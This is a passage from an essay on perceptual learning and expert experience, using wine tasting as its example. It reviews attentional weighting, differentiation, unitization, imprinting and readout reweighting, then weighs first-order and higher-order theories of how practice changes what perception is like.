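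Goldstone's border effect does not quite fit the formula above. A single weight on size stretches every step equally, so the step from the second size to the third should gain no more than the step from the first to the second. The formula can fit the result only if the weight varies along the dimension and peaks at the border.

Categorical perception, as Goldstone and Hendrickson describe it in their paper of that name, is better discrimination across a category border than within a category, for equal physical differences. Speech provides the best-documented examples. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues made a series of evenly spaced syllables running from "be" to "de", and listeners told two of them apart more accurately when one sounded like "be" and the other like "de". Some of these effects are not learned, since chinchillas and crickets also show categorical perception of sound. But expert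 musicians show a pronounced effect for pitch intervals that novices lack, which suggests that musical training sharpened the borders between semitones.

A trained musician also has names for the intervals, and two tones with different names are easier to tell apart than two with the same name, even if training has not changed how they sound. Bornstein and Korda proposed in 1984 that labels might explain this advantage without any change in perception. Experiments on colour support this idea, since occupying people with a verbal task can reduce or remove the advantage for shades with different names. The same objection applies to Goldstone's squares, because people could have compared the category names they had learned. But labels explain the gain at the border much better than the gain elsewhere on the trained dimension, where both squares had the same name.

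### Differentiation

William James noted in 1890 that a drinker can learn to tell the upper half of a bottle of a certain wine from the lower half by taste. Changes in attention weights cannot explain every such improvement. A novice might register only the sum of tannin and acidity, as harshness. A wine with tannin 6 and acidity 4 and another with tannin 4 and acidity 6 would then both have a harshness of 10. The distance between them is w|10 − 10|, which is zero for any weight w, so their similarity is exp(0) = 1. The novice can tell either wine from one with tannin 6 and acidity 6, which has a harshness of 12, but he cannot tell the first two apart by attending more to harshness.

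If practice leads him to perceive two separate dimensions and he weights them equally, the distance between the two wines becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Their similarity falls from 1 to 0.14.

A wine taster can learn to taste tannin and acidity separately only if the nerves from his mouth carry recoverable information about each, rather than only their total. Sensory signals can contain more detail than people can use at first. In one common task, people judge whether a line lies slightly above or below another. After training, they can detect displacements smaller than the spacing between the light-sensitive cells in the eye. This is possible because the regions to which visual cells respond overlap, so a tiny displacement changes the balance of activity among several of them.

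Rosenthal's best reply about wine also involved a novice with one muddled scale, but there the novice's thoughts about his sensations were muddled, whereas in differentiation the sensations themselves are. A novice who has to guess which glass is the sharp one should beat chance only if his sensations already differ between the two wines.

Goldstone and Steyvers (2001), in *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning*, looked for differentiation with dimensions that nobody could have learned before. They made artificial faces by blending four photographs in varying proportions. The proportions within one pair of photographs set a face's position on one dimension, and the proportions within the other pair set its position on the second. People first learned to sort the faces by one dimension and ignore the other, and then had to learn a new way of sorting the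 same faces.

After the first task, some people learned a new category border based only on the formerly irrelevant dimension, while others learned a diagonal border that depended on both dimensions. Attentional weighting predicts that the diagonal border will be easier to learn. Suppose training left weights of 0.8 on the old relevant dimension and 0.2 on the other. Two faces that differ by 2 on the formerly irrelevant dimension are then only 0.4 apart, but two that differ by 1 on each dimension are 1.0 apart. Yet people learned the diagonal border more slowly. Hendrickson's explanation is that the first task had taught them to perceive the faces as varying in two distinct ways. This made a rule that used one dimension easier to learn than a rule that combined both, even when that dimension was the one they had been disregarding.

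Jones and Goldstone (2013) describe this as learning to break an integral space into its component dimensions. Attentional weighting also contributed, because people did worse when a previously relevant dimension became irrelevant. General practice with unusual faces is unlikely to explain the learning, since performance fell further when the experimenters replaced both dimensions than when they replaced only one.

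Art students and vision scientists are better than other people, in some circumstances, at attending separately to the dimensions of colour. It is less certain that wine tasters develop a similar skill. Melcher and Schooler found suggestive evidence in 1996 that expert wine tasters, unlike non-experts, isolate features that correspond closely to the vocabulary of wine. Their finding fits both accounts, because tasters might have learned words for dimensions that practice had already separated, or the words might have directed the separation.

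Experiments show that differentiation can occur without labels or feedback. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk hung cut-out shapes within sight of caged rats, which later learned to discriminate the shapes better than rats that had lived with other shapes. People also get better at telling meaningless scribbles apart even when nobody corrects them. But learning usually goes faster when different stimuli have different labels or require different responses, and the face experiments gave people both categories and feedback. For some distinctions these aids may be nearly necessary. Japanese speakers can learn to tell English "r" from "l" even in unfamiliar voices, but they apparently need to train on natural words from many voices and get immediate feedback on each answer.

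### Unitization

Practice can also teach people to perceive several parts as one unit. Fluent readers seem to recognise a familiar word as a whole rather than letter by letter. Dog experts find pictures of dogs much harder to recognise upside down, as nearly everyone does with faces, perhaps because they have learned to recognise the whole arrangement at once.

Getting faster at a task with several parts is not enough to show this, because the expert might just have become faster at each part. Goldstone (2000), in *Unitization during category learning*, devised a way to separate these possibilities using drawings made of five connected line segments. In the harder task, one drawing, labeled ABCDE for its segments, belonged in one category, and drawings that differed from it in a single segment, such as ABCDZ and VBCDE, belonged in the other. Any segment could differ, so people had to take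 account of all five before they could safely put ABCDE in its category. In the easier task, they had to distinguish ABCDE from ABCYE, which required only the fourth segment.

Responses to ABCDE started out slower in the harder task but improved much more. Goldstone then asked how fast people could be at the harder task if they detected each segment independently. Let F(t) be the probability of detecting one segment by time t. If five independent detections run side by side, the probability of finishing all of them by that time is

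F(t) × F(t) × F(t) × F(t) × F(t) = F(t)⁵

If a person detects one segment within a fifth of a second on half of all trials, and detects five segments independently at the same speed, she will detect all five in that time on only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of trials. To detect all five in time on half of trials, she would have to detect each one in time on 87% of trials. Checking the segments one after another would be slower still. So if F(t) is the probability of detecting one segment by time t, and people respond faster than F(t)⁵ allows, they are not detecting five segments independently at the speed measured with one segment.

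Response times include the time taken to press a key, which people do once however many segments they have to detect. Counting this extra time five times would make the prediction too slow, so people could be faster than predicted without unitization. Goldstone therefore estimated the extra time with a control task that did not require detecting segments. When two independent durations are added, the Fourier transform of the total's distribution is the product of their separate transforms, so he could divide out the extra time. Even after this correction, people who had practised for long enough were faster than independent detection predicted.

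The improvement did not appear when people could not join the parts into a unit, for instance because the order of the segments changed from trial to trial. This counts against the idea that people had merely become quicker at detecting each segment. The comparison with F(t)⁵ rules out independent detection, but it does not show that people had acquired a single detector for ABCDE. They might instead have pooled evidence from the five segments. Detection times might also have risen and fallen together because people were more alert on some trials than others, in which case the slowest of the five would take less extra time than the formula predicts. The correction is also open to question, since Sheu and Ratcliff had criticised the Fourier method in 1995.

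In Shiffrin and Lightfoot's 1997 experiments, people searched among shapes for a target they could identify only by a combination of three line segments. Over many sessions, each extra shape in the display slowed them less and less. When the experimenters made new shapes from the same segments, search went back to the speed of the first session. When they kept the old shapes and changed which ones were targets, search stayed as fast as before. Familiarity with the segments cannot explain the improvement, because the new shapes contained the same segments.

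Some combinations of features are hard to fuse through practice. In a study by Treisman and Gelade, people searched for letters with a particular colour and shape, and the effect of the distracting letters barely changed over 1,664 trials. Line segments seem much easier to fuse than colour and shape. A few weeks of practice fuses lines, but that doesn't show that years of tasting fuse a Barolo's smell, sourness and astringency, which are perceived through different senses.

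Unitization does not require labels or feedback. Fiser and Aslin showed people scenes in which some shapes regularly appeared together, and people later found those combinations more familiar than combinations of shapes that had varied independently. Category learning influences which units form, though. Pevtzow and Goldstone had people sort the same drawings in different ways, and they became fastest at detecting the groups of segments that mattered for their own way of sorting.

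Unitization and differentiation have opposite effects, but Goldstone's review suggests that the same statistics could drive both. Parts that regularly occur together and call for the same response tend to merge, and parts that vary independently tend to separate. Tannin and acidity vary partly independently across wines, so a drinker with wide experience has more reason to separate them than someone who drinks only young Barolo, where both are usually high.

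### Imprinting

The clearest sign of imprinting is that people do better with the particular items they have seen before, even when the details that distinguish those items don't matter to the task. After several hours of judging how many dots were on a screen, participants in an experiment by Palmeri judged 11 dots as quickly as 6, but only in arrangements they had practised. Doctors diagnose skin disorders more easily when a case resembles one they have seen, even if the resemblance has no bearing on the diagnosis. A single earlier encounter can help people identify a faint or brief stimulus three weeks later.

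People can imprint on features as well as on whole stimuli. In a study by Austerweil and Griffiths, people looked through a set of pictures for up to five minutes, with no task except to investigate them. They then chose which new pictures belonged with the set. People who had always seen certain parts together picked only new pictures that kept those parts together, while people who had seen the parts vary independently also accepted other combinations. No one told either group what to look for or whether their choices were right.

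Exposure can have such effects because the stimuli contain regularities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "unsupervised" models of perceptual learning, which learn recurring patterns from many unlabelled inputs. In a simple version, the detector that responds most strongly to an input shifts slightly towards it. Suppose a drinker has a detector tuned to wines at (4, 4) and keeps tasting wines at (6, 6). If each glass moves the detector a tenth of the remaining distance, ten glasses will move it about 65% of the way, to roughly (5.3, 5.3).

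Imprinting may leave perception unchanged when a person stores whole stimuli. James and Eleanor Gibson called this enrichment. Memories accumulate and support better inferences, but the person processes the stimulus as before. A taster who remembers hundreds of wines might recognise a Barolo by comparing it with them, although it tastes exactly as it did on her first day. Acquiring a detector for a new feature more plausibly changes perception, because she can use the feature to perceive wines she has never tasted.

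Category labels can influence feature imprinting, though they are not necessary for it. In 1997, Schyns and Rodet taught two groups the same three categories of grey, cell-like blobs in different orders. Blobs in one category had a dark part X, those in another had a part Y, and those in the third had X and Y side by side. Both groups then saw a blob with X and Y apart from each other. The group that had learned X and Y first put it in the XY category in 88% of responses, compared with 19% for the group that had learned XY first. The group that started with XY had apparently learned it as a single part and did not recognise it when X and Y were separated.

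These groups ended up with the same three labels and, apparently, the same three categories, yet they seem to have experienced the parts differently. If so, knowing someone's categories is not enough to know how things look to her. But the result is weaker evidence about perception than it appears, because people were choosing labels. Both groups might have seen the separated parts in the same way and disagreed about what "XY" covered. Hendrickson classes this as imprinting because the learning was so quick, but he is unsure whether imprinting and unitization are different processes.

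### Fixed signals and a better readout

All four mechanisms change something about how a person perceives a stimulus or stores it. Dosher recalls that she and Lu arrived at an alternative in 1998, and learned only later that Mollon and Danilova had developed it independently. On their theory, the early sensory signals can stay as they were while the brain changes how much each signal contributes to a decision. Petrov, Dosher and Lu, in *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning* (2005), turned this into a working model. Its decision depends on a weighted sum:

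u = Σ w·a

Here a is the activity of one sensory channel and w is the weight, or strength, of its connection to the decision. The channels respond to particular orientations and levels of detail in an image. Learning changes the weights but not the channels.

Changing the weights on perceptual channels can raise d′ considerably. Suppose a taster has a dryness channel whose average activity is 1 unit higher for a tannic wine than for a soft one, and a fruit channel that responds equally to both. Each channel's activity varies randomly and independently from sip to sip, with a standard deviation of 1. If she gives each channel a weight of 1, the averages of the weighted sum u for the two wines are 1 apart. The standard deviation of u is √2, or about 1.41, so her d′ is 1/1.41, or 0.71. If the weight on fruit falls to zero, the averages are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation drops to 1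 and d′ rises to 1.0. She tells the wines apart better because the fruit channel, which added only noise, no longer affects her answer.

In this example, no weighting can take her beyond 1.0, because that is all the dryness channel provides. Improvement beyond what the original signals could support would therefore show that the signals had changed. This is hard to establish in practice because experimenters rarely know how much information the original signals contained.

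The weights change by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Channels that tend to be active when the decision unit favours "tannic" gain influence over that answer. This explains how people can improve without feedback. If a taster gives the right answer on 70% of trials, her answers are a rough guide to the truth, and a channel that tracks tannin will agree with them more often than one that tracks fruit. *Perceptual learning without feedback in non-stationary contexts* (Petrov, Dosher and Lu, 2006) examined such learning, and according to the *Perceptual Learning Project Page*, the experiment confirmed the model's predictions about feedback. The model needs no category label beyond the answers the task requires.

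In the main experiment of *A Computational Model of Perceptual Learning through Incremental Channel Re-weighting*, Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2003) tested the model by having 13 people judge the tilt of small striped patches, with feedback, over eight one-hour sessions and 9,600 trials. The patches and task stayed the same, but the researchers embedded the patches in visual noise and switched between two kinds of it during training. People improved overall but got worse after every switch, and these drops in performance did not shrink even after five switches. The model produced the same pattern because weights that suited one kind of noise worked poorly for the other and had to adjust each time.

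If people had learned a separate set of weights for each kind of noise, switching between kinds should eventually have stopped hurting their performance. The result therefore supports a single readout that keeps adjusting. It does not rule out changes in the sensory signals, and Petrov and colleagues claim only that reweighting is sufficient to explain their results.

Narrow gains from practice do not show whether learning changes the sensory signals or only the weights given to them. People who practise judging lines of one orientation often gain little when the lines turn through a right angle, and researchers have taken this as evidence that learning alters early stages of vision. But different channels respond to the two orientations, so weights learned on one set of channels would not help with the other either. A better test keeps the sensory signals the same and changes the task so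 that it draws on a different readout. If practice has altered the signals, it should affect performance on the second task, whereas new weights need not. Ahissar and Hochstein ran a similar test in 1993. People looked at arrays of short lines and either located the line whose orientation differed from the rest or judged which way the whole array was longer. They improved at whichever task they practised, with little or no transfer to the other. This favours reweighting if both tasks used the same signals, though they may have relied on different information in the arrays.

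Reweighting can also imitate differentiation. If the novice who confused (6, 4) with (4, 6) has separate channels for tannin and acidity but adds them with equal weights, u is 10 for both wines. Changing the weight on acidity from 1 to −1 changes u to 2 for the tannic wine and −2 for the sharp one, so he can now sort them perfectly even though neither channel has changed. The two explanations differ in how far the improvement should extend. A novice who has acquired new perceptual dimensions should be able to use them when he matches wines, judges how similar they are or notices that a glass is unusual. If only one readout has changed, his gain should be largely confined to the judgement he practised.

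By this measure, Goldstone's experiments with squares give some support to a wider change, because people who trained on sorting got better at judging whether two squares were identical. They might still have improved by silently using the category names, or through a readout common to both tasks. Dosher (2020) allows that learning may sometimes combine changes in the signals with changes in their weights, and a taster who has tried several hundred glasses has had plenty of opportunity for both.

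## The first-order account of expert experience

The mechanisms of perceptual learning explain how a taster gets better at telling wines apart, but not why wine should taste any different to her. Two philosophers could agree about every signal and weight in her brain and still disagree about whether the tannin now stands out in her experience or she has only become better at answering the experimenter's question.

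First-order theorists explain expert experience without appealing to thoughts about sensations. They hold that what a wine is like for a taster depends on how her perception represents it or on which of its features she attends to. If practice changes either of these, it changes her experience.

### Experience as representation

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye developed two of the best-known first-order theories. Both held that an experience represents things as having certain properties, and that what the experience is like consists in those properties. On this view, the roughness the taster notices is a property her experience attributes to the wine or to her gums, and she can notice it without being aware of the experience itself. If two drinkers' experiences represent exactly the same properties, the wine tastes the same to both.

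In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske explained representation by function. A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank because its function is to indicate that, and the senses represent colours and sounds because evolution gave them the function of indicating those. This leaves little room for expertise, since evolution fixed these functions long before any wine taster began training. Dretske thought that learning changes what people believe about the things they see much more than it changes how those things look. To explain expert experience, his theory would have to allow practice to give sensory states new functions, such as indicating tannin separately from acidity.

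Tye's theory, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), adapts more easily. He required the content of an experience to be "poised", or ready to influence what the person believes and wants, and nonconceptual, so that someone can experience a precise shade of red without having a concept of that shade. If practice leads a drinker to register tannin separately and makes this information available to his beliefs, the wine will taste different to him whether or not he has the concept of tannin.

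Because Tye's theory requires content to be poised, reweighting early sensory signals could change a taster's experience, provided that it made a signal available to her beliefs and did more than improve one kind of answer. If experience depended only on the early signals, a taster who improved by reweighting them would taste exactly what she tasted before, and the philosopher who thinks she only answers better would be right.

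Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that perception is by nature nonconceptual and iconic, where "iconic" means roughly that it represents things as a picture does and not as a sentence does. For colour, he cites evidence from developmental psychology that infants perceive colours in categories but do not normally use colour concepts. Nearly all his evidence comes from vision, though he expects it to apply to the other senses that locate things in space. He includes smell among these, because blindfolded people can follow a scent across grass and do worse with one nostril blocked. His case therefore applies better to a wine's smell than to its sourness.

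Block uses this picture of perception to argue against higher-order thought theory, but Rosenthal can accept much of it. He and Berger also think that mental qualities contain no concepts. For Rosenthal, the concepts belong to the thought that makes a quality conscious. Block's argument therefore works against Rosenthal only if it adds the premise that a perception can be conscious without that kind of thought.

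### What the woodcutter sees

First-order theorists also disagree with one another about what an expert's perception represents. Much of their argument concerns Siegel's woodcutter, to whom pines came to look different as she worked. Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, sets out Siegel's reasoning, which compares the woodcutter's visual experience of the pines before she could recognise them with her visual experience of them afterwards:

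1. Her overall experience of the pines is different afterwards.
2. If her overall experience is different, her visual experience is different.
3. If her visual experience is different, it represents something different.
4. If it represents something different, the difference is that it now represents the trees as pines.

Rosenthal would reject the third step. He could say that the woodcutter's vision represents the grove just as it did before, but that she is now aware of more of what she sees. Dretske and Tye accept the third step because they hold that a difference in experience is a difference in what the experience represents. Siegel's first-order critics mostly dispute the fourth step instead, because the trees might look different without looking like pines.

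### A new way of attending to wrens

One of these critics, Richard Price, suggested in 2009 that people who have learned to recognise pines begin to attend to the features that distinguish them, such as the colour or thickness of the bark. Connolly disagrees and thinks the change in attention comes before recognition. In his example, someone who cannot yet recognise wrens looks at one in various ways, sometimes attending to the tail and sometimes to the plumage. If attending to the colour of the plumage happens to let her tell wrens from other birds, that way of attending gets reinforced and the others fade. The wren then looks different to her, and its new look helps her learn to recognise wrens. Connolly takes this model from Goldstone and two colleagues, who call it "blind flailing" after the way infants move their arms at random and repeat the movements that work.

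The order matters to the argument with Siegel because if a wren can take on its new look before the woman can recognise wrens, the new look does not depend on her being able to recognise them. Connolly compares her to someone who has never played tennis and hits a good backhand while defending herself against a volley of balls. Lessons would teach this player to do reliably what she had already done once. In the same way, he thinks, learning to recognise wrens lets a person repeat at will a way of attending that she could have hit on by luck.

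The explanation depends on attention changing how things look, and there is evidence that it can. Carrasco, Ling and Read found in 2004 that drawing people's attention to a striped patch, without any eye movement, made its contrast seem higher. People also seldom notice how they attend, which helps the explanation. Chicken sexers estimate that they need about 2.4 months to learn to sex day-old chicks with 95% accuracy, and Connolly says that they are entirely unaware of the change in their attention that makes this possible.

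But Connolly needs the beginner to have the same experience as the expert the first time she happens to look in the right way, and he supports this mainly with the tennis analogy. Siegel could answer that their experiences differ because the beginner sees the brown plumage more vividly, while the expert sees a bird that looks like a wren. The model also requires something to pick out the useful way of attending. In the pine grove example, somebody had told the woodcutter which trees were pines, so a label might be needed to select the right pattern of attention, even if it isn't part of the resulting experience.

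The account implies that a novice who could attend to a mouthful of wine exactly as an expert taster does would taste that mouthful the same way. Barry Smith's experience with the Condrieu fits this well, because one remark about apricot kernels was enough to change it. A remark like that would not work for a novice who registers tannin and acidity only as a single harshness.

### Learning new units

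Arstila, in *Perceptual learning explains two candidates for cognitive penetration*, relies on mechanisms that go beyond attention. Siegel's second example is a person learning to read Cyrillic, who at first looks at each letter and later takes in whole words. Arstila explains this by unitization and the pines by differentiation, in which the needles of pines and spruces come to look more distinct, perhaps because their size, shape or contours stand out differently. Since psychologists already know that practice has such effects, he sees no need to suppose that the concept of a pine influences the woodcutter's vision. He admits that this removes a reason to believe in such an influence but does not rule it out.

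He also argues that these mechanisms are not part of cognition. Learners usually cannot say what they now do differently, and familiarity with an object affects how people see it within about a tenth of a second, too soon for beliefs to intervene. Beliefs could still have shaped the months of learning beforehand, as Jenkin thinks they do in chess, though Burnston (2021) argues that they do not influence the learning itself.

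A gap in Arstila's argument matters more for the dispute with Rosenthal. Arstila treats perceptual learning as a change in perceptual experience, arguing that the learning would otherwise not be perceptual. But a change in the woodcutter's visual system could be perceptual without affecting what she is conscious of, so he needs a theory such as Tye's to get from a perceptual change to a change in experience.

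Landers (2021), in *Specialized Visual Experiences*, proposes that experts learn to see "gestalts", abstract arrangements that many different objects share. A woodpecker, a dove and a booby differ in their details but share a bird shape. Practice might split this general shape into more specific ones for particular species, or join a set of features into a new whole. An expert on ducks sees the duck gestalt. Her visual experience represents only this shape, but because most things with that shape are ducks, she quickly and effortlessly recognises them as ducks by inference or association. Landers thinks her account could be combined with Connolly's, so that attention explains some expert experiences and new gestalts explain others.

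She begins with faces because nearly everybody is an expert on them. In 1987, Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one face to the bottom half of another and asked people to identify one of the halves. People did poorly when the halves lined up, but not when the experimenters shifted them apart. The aligned halves apparently formed a new face that interfered with recognising either part.

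Gauthier and Tarr found something similar in 1997 with Greebles, invented creatures whose few parts always have the same basic arrangement. They trained people to recognise Greebles over an average of 3,240 trials. The trained people then identified a part better when the rest of the creature kept its original arrangement than when the experimenters had turned its top parts by 15 degrees. Untrained people did not show this sensitivity, and trained people lost it when the Greebles were upside down.

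These results are hard to explain if experts merely draw better conclusions from what they see. People looking at the joined faces tried to ignore one half and couldn't. But the experiments measured recognition, from which Landers infers that experience also changed. A higher-order theorist could accept every result as a discovery about first-order states and still ask which of those states the participants were conscious of.

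Siegel herself briefly considered gestalts and rejected them, partly because not every kind of thing people learn to recognise seems to have one. A gestalt for pines must be abstract enough to fit all pines and specific enough to exclude other trees. Wine is a harder case, because Landers defines gestalts by how features are arranged in space. Music has something comparable, since a tune keeps its shape in another key. Wine has no obvious counterpart, though the balance between its tannin, acid and alcohol might serve as one.

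### Hearing speech sounds and hearing meanings

People who learn French come to hear it differently. Some philosophers conclude that fluent listeners hear what the words mean, in the way Siegel thinks the woodcutter sees that the trees are pines. O'Callaghan (2011) argues against this view in *Against hearing meanings*, using words that sound alike. If listeners heard meanings, hearing each meaning would have to be distinctive in some way, but "bank" sounds the same whether it means a riverbank or a place that keeps money. He proposes that learners come to hear features of speech that are specific to the language but have no meaning by themselves, such as its consonants and vowels.

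The philosopher Berit Brogaard disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that learners come to hear utterances in larger chunks, and argues that background information directly changes how speech sounds to them. O'Callaghan's argument leaves this possibility open because it shows only that two words can differ in meaning without sounding different. A listener's understanding of a whole sentence might still affect how its words sound.

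The argument does not transfer easily to wine or trees either. If an expert cannot tell a Barolo from a good imitation, her experience may represent both wines as Barolo and be wrong about the imitation, whereas a mistake cannot explain why "bank" sounds the same in both its meanings, since both are correct. O'Callaghan's positive proposal is more useful here than his argument from like-sounding words, because it allows a musician's hearing to change a great deal without the music's theoretical categories becoming part of what she hears. She might hear every interval in a chord more distinctly but know only by inference that the harmony is quartal.

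### Weighting as a way of perceiving kinds

Ransom (2020), in *Attentional Weighting in Perceptual Learning*, accepts that experts learn to attend differently but reaches the opposite conclusion to Connolly's. She thinks attentional weighting is part of the process by which experts come to represent high-level properties, such as being a yellow warbler, in perceptual experience. Low-level properties, like colour and shape, are inputs to this process.

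In *Expert Knowledge by Perception* (2020), Ransom explains that the weights work as evidence. The eyes and the shape of the face are good evidence that a bird is a barn owl, while the legs, colour and beak are better evidence for a blue heron. Practice increases a feature's weight according to how well the feature indicates the category. A second process, imprinting, groups the weighted features and records how they relate to one another. The resulting network detects barn owls within perception, without help from the birdwatcher's beliefs about owls. Ransom agrees with Arstila that beliefs do not drive the change, but she doesn't think this prevents the expert from seeing the bird as a barn owl.

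Landers could describe the same network as a detector for the look that barn owls share. The network would respond equally to an owl and to a perfect model of one. Ransom would count its response to the model as a mistake about the kind, while Landers would count it as an accurate response to the look. Testing what the network responds to can't decide between these descriptions. The ability to recognise something by sight doesn't decide between them either. Block believes that people perceive faces as faces, not merely as arrangements of lines and colours, but he remarks that he can visually recognise a pipe wrench without seeing it as one.

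It matters less for expert experience than the amount of argument suggests whether the taster perceives the wine as a Barolo or only perceives a blend of grip and sourness that Barolos share, because her first-order states have changed in either case.

### The view that only judgement changes

All these accounts assume that experts have different experiences from novices. Arstila reports that the philosopher Fiona Macpherson is not convinced by Siegel's examples and suspects that the only difference is in the judgements people make about their experiences. On this view, an expert who immediately identifies a Cabernet Sauvignon makes the same inference as a slower novice, but so quickly that she no longer notices it.

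Some differences that look perceptual do seem to arise in judgement. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the blues have different names than when they share one. English speakers show no such difference. In a study with a similar method, Witthoft and colleagues thought it more likely that language affects a late stage, when people decide on their answer, than that it changes how the colours look.

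Daniel Dennett raised a deeper doubt in his 1988 essay "Quining Qualia". He imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who both used to love the flavour of Maxwell House and no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as ever but he has become a more demanding drinker. Sanborn says his standards are the same but his palate has changed, so the coffee tastes different. Dennett asked how either man could know this. The taste may have changed for Chase without his noticing, because his memory of the old taste changed with it. Alter, Howell and Kind, in *Coffee Tasters*, describe the example as casting doubt on whether the traditional idea of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, is coherent.

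The example weakens the trained taster's testimony, because she relies on years-old memories when she says that two wines once tasted alike to her. But it doesn't help a sceptic who, like Chase, claims that the taste has stayed the same and only the judgement has changed. Dennett doubted that there is any such fixed taste beyond a person's discriminations, judgements and reactions. If he is right, once these have changed there is no further question of whether the wine "really" tastes as it did.

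On The Brains Blog, Connolly answers the judgement-only view with two kinds of evidence. The first is that writers from very different times and places describe the same kind of change. The 14th-century Hindu philosopher Vedānta Deśika wrote that a person can learn to see two colours in a gemstone that he once saw as the same. Eleanor Gibson imagined a researcher who at first sees all goats as identical but after a few months can spot a particular one from far away. The second kind of evidence comes from the brain. Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel (2004) scanned people before and after training them to detect very faint patterns tilted at 45 degrees. Activity in the primary visual cortex rose after training, but only when people saw the trained pattern. Other researchers have found similar changes in hearing and touch, and in bird and dog experts looking at pictures of birds and dogs.

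He reasons that early sensory processing should change if perceptual learning alters the senses, but not if it only speeds up inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tended to regard improvements in discrimination as cognitive, but that evidence from the 1990s of change in adult sensory areas made this view harder to maintain.

The scans are weaker evidence than they seem because later parts of the brain send signals back to the primary visual cortex. A trained observer who attended harder to a familiar pattern could therefore produce more activity there without any lasting change in the cortex itself. The faint stripes used in the studies are also very different from goats or Barolo. Connolly concedes that the brain studies do not cover experience and that the testimony is anecdotal, but he thinks that each makes up for what the other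 lacks. This is reasonable up to a point. Since people say things look different, and their early visual processing has changed, a sensory change explains their reports more simply than a fast inference that happens to feel like seeing. But these studies did not show that the change in the cortex produced the change that people report.

### Changes that stay unconscious

Rosenthal can grant Connolly all of this, since he already allows that practice changes first-order states. But if he is right about blindsight and about Beauny's briefly shown images, a first-order state can have detail that makes no difference to experience. In that case, adding detail to a first-order state does not explain why wine tastes different.

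This objection also applies to Connolly's explanation of how wrens come to look different with practice. He says that a way of attending survives because of the difference it makes to experience. But people can improve their performance on stimuli they have never consciously seen, so practice could select a way of attending for its effect on performance alone, and experience might change later or not at all.

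In his 1993 paper "Conscious Experience", Dretske described someone who looks at two groups of spots that are alike except that one contains an extra spot. She sees every spot but doesn't notice that the groups differ. Dretske held that her experiences of the two groups are still different, because she consciously saw the extra spot in one of them. A novice drinker could likewise have different conscious experiences of the soft wine and the tannic wine without realising it. But a first-order theorist who says this can no longer rely on the taster's report that the two wines once tasted alike to her, because she too may have tasted the difference without noticing it.

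Tye's theory is compatible with her account. The detail in Beauny's images and in blindsight is not poised, or not fully, since people don't spontaneously form beliefs from it. The same may be true of a novice who guesses correctly which glass has more tannin but insists that they taste the same. Training makes the difference in tannin available to his beliefs, so that he can remark on it unprompted, look for it in the next glass or decide that he dislikes it, and his experience changes with it. Rosenthal's examples then show only that a change in first-order states is not enough to change experience unless it is poised, which is consistent with Tye's theory.

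Rosenthal can ask the first-order theorist why a state's readiness to influence beliefs should make any difference to what the state is like. The content of a poised state might never influence anything, whereas a higher-order thought must actually occur. The first-order theorist can reply that higher-order thoughts are seldom conscious themselves, and that it is no more obvious why an unconscious thought about a taste should make the taste conscious. Block adopts neither view and looks for the difference between conscious and unconscious seeing in the biology of perception. He therefore needs an account of which biological differences matter before he can say whether a given change in the taster's brain has changed her experience.

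First-order theorists have an advantage in the ordinary case. Nobody doubts that the novice consciously tastes his wine, and he is neither brain-damaged nor looking at an image that vanishes in a fraction of a second. If practice changes a taste he is already attending to, the simplest assumption is that his conscious experience of it changes too. Rosenthal has to say that the new detail could still be missing from the novice's awareness, and identify cases in which it is. Tye would face a serious problem if a drinker could describe, remember and act on a small difference in tannin, yet sincerely maintained that the two glasses tasted exactly alike.

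## Does perception sharpen without new concepts?

If first-order theorists are right, a wine drinker's experience can grow richer without new concepts. A wine course cannot test this, because it teaches concepts alongside tasting. Psychologists have tested it better with narrower skills, by training people on judgements they already had all the words for, exposing them to patterns too faint to see, and studying animals and babies, who have no words.

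We cannot directly confirm that someone has gained no new concept, but concepts are general, so their effects are easier to recognise. Someone who acquires the concept of tannin can apply it to any red wine, on either side of the mouth. If a new skill works in only one part of the visual field, or through only one eye, a new concept is an unlikely explanation.

### A skill that stayed in one place

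In *Where practice makes perfect in texture discrimination* (1991), Avi Karni and Dov Sagi trained adults to spot an odd patch of texture. Each display showed a field of short horizontal bars for about a hundredth of a second. Three neighbouring bars off to one side were diagonal, and people had to judge whether they formed a row or a column. They also had to identify a letter in the middle, which kept their eyes there. After a short gap, a mask of jumbled lines replaced the bars and cut off further processing. The task gets harder as the gap gets shorter, so the measure of skill was the shortest gap at which people could still judge reliably.

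That gap shrank with practice, but the improvement did not carry over to other parts of the visual field, and people who had practised with one eye benefited little when they used the other. The improvement also depended on the orientation of the background bars, though not on that of the three odd bars. A new concept would not explain this, because the learners knew what rows and columns were before they started, and that knowledge applies equally well to both eyes.

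Karni and Sagi concluded that the change probably lay in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many cells there respond mainly to one eye, one small region of the visual field and one orientation. Most cells at later stages combine signals from both eyes and cover larger regions, so a change at those stages should have helped the untrained eye too.

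In *The time course of learning a visual skill*, Karni and Sagi reported that performance improved quickly early in the first session, then hardly changed within sessions. Further improvement came hours later. Sagi and Tanne (1994) connect such gains with undisturbed REM sleep and note that people improve without reinforcement or apparent conscious effort. A strategy worked out during practice would more likely have helped straight away.

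The shortest workable gap measures the least time people needed to answer correctly. That time could have fallen without any change in how the bars looked, though people may well have come to see the odd bars stand out from the rest.

### Motion too weak to see

Watanabe, Náñez and Sasaki (2001), in *Perceptual learning without perception*, went further and exposed people to motion they could not detect. According to innovations-report's *Subliminal sights educate brain*, people looked at letters on a screen while dots moved around the letters. Most dots moved randomly, but 5% moved consistently in one direction. After 25 days, the researchers raised the proportion to 10%, which people could detect. They were 20% better than normal at seeing motion in the direction they had been exposed to.

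Nobody had asked these people to attend to the dots or told them which way any were moving. On Rosenthal's theory, someone who registers a motion without seeing it has a first-order state that no higher-order thought accompanies. So if the motion was really invisible, higher-order thoughts about it did not drive the learning. Rosenthal can accept this, because he claims only that concepts refine awareness. It would be a problem for someone who thought that people must become aware of a difference before practice can sharpen their perception of it.

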